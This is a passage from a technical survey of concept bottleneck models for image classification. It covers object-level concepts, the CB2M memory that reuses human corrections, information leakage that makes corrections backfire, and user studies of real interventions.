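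The researchers tested this on COCOLogic, a new dataset of photographs whose ten classes follow logical rules. One class requires a couch or chair and no person. Accuracy rose from 58.8 percent with concepts for the whole image to 68.8 percent when concepts for separate objects were added. Allowing more concepts for the whole image raised accuracy only to 60.0 percent, so the extra capacity does not explain the gain. Much of the gain came from the choice of object detector. The best detector had been trained on the same object categories that define the classes, and accuracy with a general-purpose detector was only 62.4 percent.

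The experiments measured accuracy and gave examples of inspection. In one photograph, examining the objects separately revealed a fork and a wine glass that were missing from the description of the whole image. Nobody corrected the concepts, so the results do not show whether corrections would work as they did on artificial scenes. The most accurate version added up the concepts from all objects, which can make it unclear which object a concept belongs to.

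High accuracy does not guarantee good concepts, either. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested other concept bottleneck models that had learned from the outputs of pretrained vision-language models instead of human labels. One task was to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 concepts, such as "necktie" and "gray hair". The models' F1 scores, which measure correct answers on a scale up to 1, were at least 0.95, as good as those of a model trained on human concept labels. But their concepts matched the human labels much less closely, with AUC scores between 0.32 and 0.51, compared with 0.75 for the model trained on human labels. Guessing normally gives an AUC of 0.5, so the lowest values are puzzling, but the gap is large. The result depended on the task and the model. On bird photographs,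 one model's concepts scored 0.79, compared with 0.91 for the model trained on human labels.

Debole and colleagues also found that concept values often contained extra information about the answer, which lets a predictor succeed even when the concepts are wrong. The Darmstadt researchers cite this work and concede that describing objects separately does not remove the problem. The extra information can interfere with correction because a person can only correct what a concept's name suggests. If the value for "necktie" partly encodes something else about the face, changing it to match the photograph may make the answer worse, as happened when Koh and colleagues entered true values into one of their x-ray models.

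## Reusing human corrections of wrongly recognized concepts

Steinmann and colleagues' concept bottleneck memory model (CB2M) stores interventions and reuses them. It deals with errors in the concept module, such as missing a crow's black wings because of glare, whereas the explanation loss from the CLEVR-Hans work corrects the predictor.

### How the memory works

CB2M adds a memory to a trained concept bottleneck model and leaves both parts of the model unchanged. The memory consists of two lists. One holds the encodings of inputs on which the model made a mistake. An encoding is the set of numbers that enters the last layer of the concept module. The other list holds the person's corrections, each linked to an encoding.

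For every new input, the system finds the most similar stored mistake, using the straight-line distance between the two encodings:

distance = √ Σ (e_i − m_i)²

Here e is the encoding of the new input and m is the encoding of the stored mistake. If the distance is at most a threshold t_d, the system overwrites the new input's concept values with the stored correction, and the predictor computes the answer from the corrected values. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

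In their test on birds, Steinmann and colleagues set t_d to 3.5. Suppose the memory contains the crow in the glare, with the correction "black wings = 1", and the model wrongly outputs 0 for "black wings" on two new photographs of crows. The first is 2.9 from the stored mistake, which is less than 3.5, so the system changes the value to 1 and the answer becomes "crow". The second is 4.1 away, so the system leaves the wrong value in place and the answer is "gull".

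A larger t_d would fix the second crow too, but it could also apply the correction to photographs it does not fit. If a gull in the same light lay at a distance of 4.5, a threshold of 5 would cause the model to record its wings as black and classify it as a crow. Steinmann and colleagues therefore look for the largest t_d at which reused corrections do not turn right answers into wrong ones. They fill the memory with the model's mistakes on the validation images, add the true concept values as corrections, and test thresholds on the training images. Each test takes little compute because it involves no training.

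For a whole dataset, they state the condition more loosely, requiring only that accuracy be at least as high with the reused corrections as without them. Taken literally, this would allow t_d to grow until the harm canceled out the benefit. In practice they seem to have chosen t_d cautiously, because the system altered only 1 to 3 percent of the test inputs that the model had already classified correctly.

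The memory can also flag likely mistakes for a person to check. This requires examples with known answers but doesn't require earlier corrections. The system stores mistakes in which both the concept values and the answer were wrong, and it flags a new input if at least k of them lie within t_d of it. For the birds, k was between 2 and 4 and t_d was 10 or 11. A generous threshold makes sense because a false alarm only takes up a person's time.

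### What reuse achieved

Steinmann and colleagues tested reusing corrections on three datasets, with a simulated user supplying the corrections. The first contained the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues had used, altered by blur, color changes, noise or blacked-out areas. The other two contained handwritten digits. The model had to recognize the digit as a concept and then answer whether it was even or odd. The researchers had removed 95 percent of the nines from the training images in one of these datasets. In the other, color was a confounder, and the corrections came from a small set of images without this confounder.

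They also compared the memory with fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the data that produced the corrections. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

| Dataset | Base model | With memory | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 64.8 | 69.1 | 74.7 |
| Digits with few nines | 91.2 | 94.0 | 91.8 |
| Colored digits | 68.6 | 74.9 | 88.1 |

The memory improved on the base model every time, but fine-tuning was better on the birds and much better on the colored digits. After only one pass through the data, however, fine-tuning reached 67.4, 91.8 and 70.6 percent on the three datasets, behind the memory on each.

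The overall gains are small because the system reused corrections on few inputs. On those inputs, the effect was large:

| Dataset | Selected inputs, before | Selected inputs, after | Mistakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered birds | 5.0 | 88.7 | 87 |
| Digits with few nines | 22.5 | 93.7 | 64 |
| Colored digits | 20.1 | 85.9 | 73 |

The first two columns of numbers give accuracy in percent. The last gives the percentage of the model's mistakes that received no reused correction. Steinmann and colleagues let many mistakes go uncorrected to avoid making right answers wrong. They also point out that some mistakes are isolated cases, with no similar mistake to learn from.

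An average of 289 bird photographs, about 5 percent of the test set, received a reused correction. That is enough to explain the four-point gain in the final answers. However, the reported rise in concept accuracy over all altered birds, from 94.7 to 98.7 percent, is probably an error, because correcting 5 percent of the photographs would add only about 0.6 points.

The bird test is also easier than it looks, because Steinmann and colleagues filled the memory with corrections for the original test photographs and then reused them on altered copies of those photographs. A copy shows the same bird, so the stored correction fits whenever the system finds the right original. The test measures whether the system recognizes a photograph after a change in conditions, but it provides little evidence about whether a correction for one crow would help with a different crow.

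The digits are better evidence because the corrections had to carry over to different images. Reusing corrections also helped when the researchers removed each of the other digits instead of the nines, raising average accuracy from 92.9 to 95.0 percent. In a harder test, they trained a model on handwritten digits and applied it to photographs of house numbers, where it did hardly better than guessing. Reused corrections raised its accuracy from 51.0 to 57.3 percent.

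The system reused no corrections on ordinary handwritten digits because the model had no systematic fault there. The model was already right 97.7 percent of the time, and its few mistakes were very different from each other.

### Finding mistakes for a person to check

A simple way to find likely mistakes is to look for low softmax confidence, which means that the model assigns a low probability to its chosen answer. Steinmann and colleagues used AUROC to compare this method with the memory. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a method ranks a random mistake as more suspicious than a random right answer, so guessing gives 50.

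| Dataset | Memory | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 84.8 | 83.7 |
| Birds with a confounder | 85.1 | 77.4 |
| Digits with few nines | 88.7 | 90.7 |
| Colored digits | 83.4 | 65.7 |
| Ordinary digits | 64.6 | 93.3 |

The confounder in the second row was a small colored patch in the corner of each training image, with a different color for each species. The test images had no patch. The memory did clearly better on both confounded datasets, probably because a shortcut can make a model confident in a wrong answer. Both methods had access to a few images without the confounder, and the memory made better use of them.

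On ordinary digits the memory did far worse, again because the mistakes did not resemble each other. Having a person correct the inputs it flagged would have brought only 6 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 58 percent for softmax confidence. A user may not know in advance whether the mistakes will resemble each other. On the four datasets where Steinmann and colleagues combined the two methods, the combination did at least as well as the better one.

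### A memory or further training

Given the results for fine-tuning, accuracy alone is a weak argument for the memory, but Steinmann and colleagues argue that the memory has other advantages. A new correction takes effect at once, while repeatedly fine-tuning a large model takes a lot of computation. A person can also inspect the stored corrections and delete one that turns out to be wrong, whereas fine-tuning spreads its effect over the model's weights. Inspection would presumably require keeping the original images too, since an encoding is only a list of numbers.

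Being able to delete corrections matters because the method assumes they are right. A wrong correction stored in the memory can spoil the answers for all similar inputs until someone removes it, whereas a wrong intervention in an ordinary model spoils only one answer. Steinmann and colleagues warn that a malicious user could add false corrections. A larger memory also creates more opportunities for bad matches. Accuracy on the selected inputs fell somewhat as the memory grew, even though all the corrections were true.

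*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared several kinds of concept bottleneck models and found that the models that gained more from correct interventions also lost more from incorrect ones.

### When a true correction makes the answer worse

The memory is useful only if entering a true concept value tends to improve the answer. It may not do so when concept values carry the kind of extra information that Debole and colleagues found, called information leakage.

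Suppose a concept module outputs 0.95 for "black wings" on every crow and 0.85 on every raven. A person would read both numbers as "yes", but a predictor trained on them can use the difference to tell the two species apart. If a person corrects a raven's 0.85 to a clear "yes", the predictor receives a value typical of crows and classifies the raven as a crow.

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training lets a unit encode more than its concept, because it rewards the unit for predicting the concept but does not penalize it for encoding other things. They left some properties of the images off the list of concepts and measured how much the concept units still revealed about them, beyond what the true concept values would reveal. On Shapes3D, a set of artificial scenes, the units removed about 18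 percent of the uncertainty about withheld properties that mattered for the task and 21 percent for one that did not. For a network without concepts, the figures were 46 and 43 percent. On bird photographs, the figure was only 3.8 percent for both kinds of model.

Another of their datasets shows how much a model can depend on leakage. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model was right 99.9 percent of the time, while two variants that pass only yes-or-no values to the predictor were right about 24 percent. On photographs, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the standard model's error. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with accuracy dipping partway through a series of corrections. Both works propose an extra training penalty against leakage and report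 that corrections then worked more reliably.

However, Almudévar and colleagues trained the two parts of their standard models jointly, so the predictor could learn to use whatever the concept module passed on. Steinmann and colleagues trained theirs independently. In that scheme, which comes from Koh and colleagues, the predictor learns from the true values 0 and 1, so it never encounters the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, and a corrected value is the kind of input it was trained on. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that interventions generally worked best with independent training. On a dataset of skin diseases, interventions increased the error under every other scheme.

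The objection about leakage therefore mostly doesn't apply to CB2M as Steinmann and colleagues tested it. But independent training may not fully prevent leakage. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports severe leakage in independently trained models on one dataset, where the leakage made interventions less effective.

### Automatically generated concepts

Independent training needs true concept labels, but many newer models avoid labeling by generating their concepts automatically. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested how this affects interventions. They generated images of two types of fictional robots, which differ in body parts such as the shape of the feet. Since they had written the rule for the robots themselves, they knew the true value of every concept. The table shows the basic model's percentage accuracy before and after correction with true values.

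| Concepts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule | 84.5 | 92.0 |
| Those a person might list from examples | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| The same list, labeled by CLIP | 71.9 | 53.6 |
| Chosen by a language model | 72.7 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 68.4 |

In the first two rows, the predictor had learned from true concept values, and corrections helped. In the last three, correcting concepts to their true values made the model worse. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept values with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. A person would read the rounded answers the same way, but accuracy fell by almost or exactly as much as with the true values. The model had relied on extra information in the unrounded numbers, which any intervention erased.

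They found the same contrast in photographs of 25 bird species, although with only one training run. Without corrections, the model with automatic labels was 84.8 percent accurate and the model with human labels 39.6 percent. Correcting every concept lowered the first to 44.5 percent and raised the second to 70.6. The automatic-label model's higher accuracy without corrections gives some support to Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is often necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that training can exploit it without making interventions useless.

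These results would matter for CB2M if someone attached its memory to a model with automatic concepts, because the memory would then repeat harmful corrections. Steinmann and colleagues present CB2M as an extension for many kinds of concept bottleneck models, requiring only access to the encodings and the ability to intervene. The search for t_d offers some protection, because it should show that reuse lowers accuracy and settle on a very small threshold, but that would only switch the memory off.

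Independent training does not help with a missing concept either. In the second row of the table, 40 percent of the test robots had foot shapes that were not listed. Even with every concept corrected, the model classified only 77 percent of those robots correctly, compared with 92 percent of the rest.

### Corrections from people

Human feedback differs from a simulated user's in several ways, including how it treats features that are out of view. Koh and colleagues, and later Steinmann and colleagues, gave all photographs of a bird species the same concept values, decided by majority vote. If a bird's wings are out of view, a person might reasonably enter 0 for "black wings" although the label for that species is 1. Shin and colleagues simulated this habit on photographs for which the model already had every concept right, and the error rose to more than seven times its original level. In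 CB2M, such an entry would also affect similar photographs.

Even a fairly reliable person may help less than the simulations suggest. Skirzyński and colleagues simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80 percent of the time. With the concepts from the true rule, correcting at most one concept per robot raised accuracy from 84.5 to 88.6 percent, but having the expert correct all of them raised it only to 86.0. A language model that was about as reliable on average helped much less, because its errors were concentrated on the concept that most often needed correction. A memory that reuses corrections would tend to repeat errors of this kind.

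Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, studied real corrections with 705 participants. Their models used six concepts and independent training. Each participant classified ten items, and the model got eight of them right. One group had no help, another saw the model's answer, a third also saw the concepts, and the last could change the concepts and watch the answer change. The table shows the percentage of participants' final decisions that were right.

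| Task | No help | Answer only | Concepts shown | Concepts changeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent or legitimate email | 76 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| Two species of sparrow | 73 | 79 | 82 | 83 |

Participants who could change concepts did not do significantly better in either task than those who saw only the model's answer. About a third of them never changed a concept. Those who did reached 86 percent accuracy on the sparrows, significantly better than participants who saw only the answer. But they had chosen to make corrections and may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because excluding the inactive participants did not change the result for the emails.

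The concepts were clearer in the sparrow task than in the email task. For example, it is easier to tell whether a sparrow has a striped chest than whether an email has an "operational tone". Participants changed 33 percent of the wrong concept values and 5 percent of the right ones for sparrows, compared with 22 percent and 9 percent for emails. If more than about 71 percent of the values shown for the emails were right, most of the changes to them replaced a right value with a wrong one.

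People probably did not mean some of these changes as corrections, since the interface invited them to try changes and see how the answer changed. That is harmless when the model discards each change after use. A system that stores changes and applies them to other inputs would need people to indicate which ones they meant to keep.
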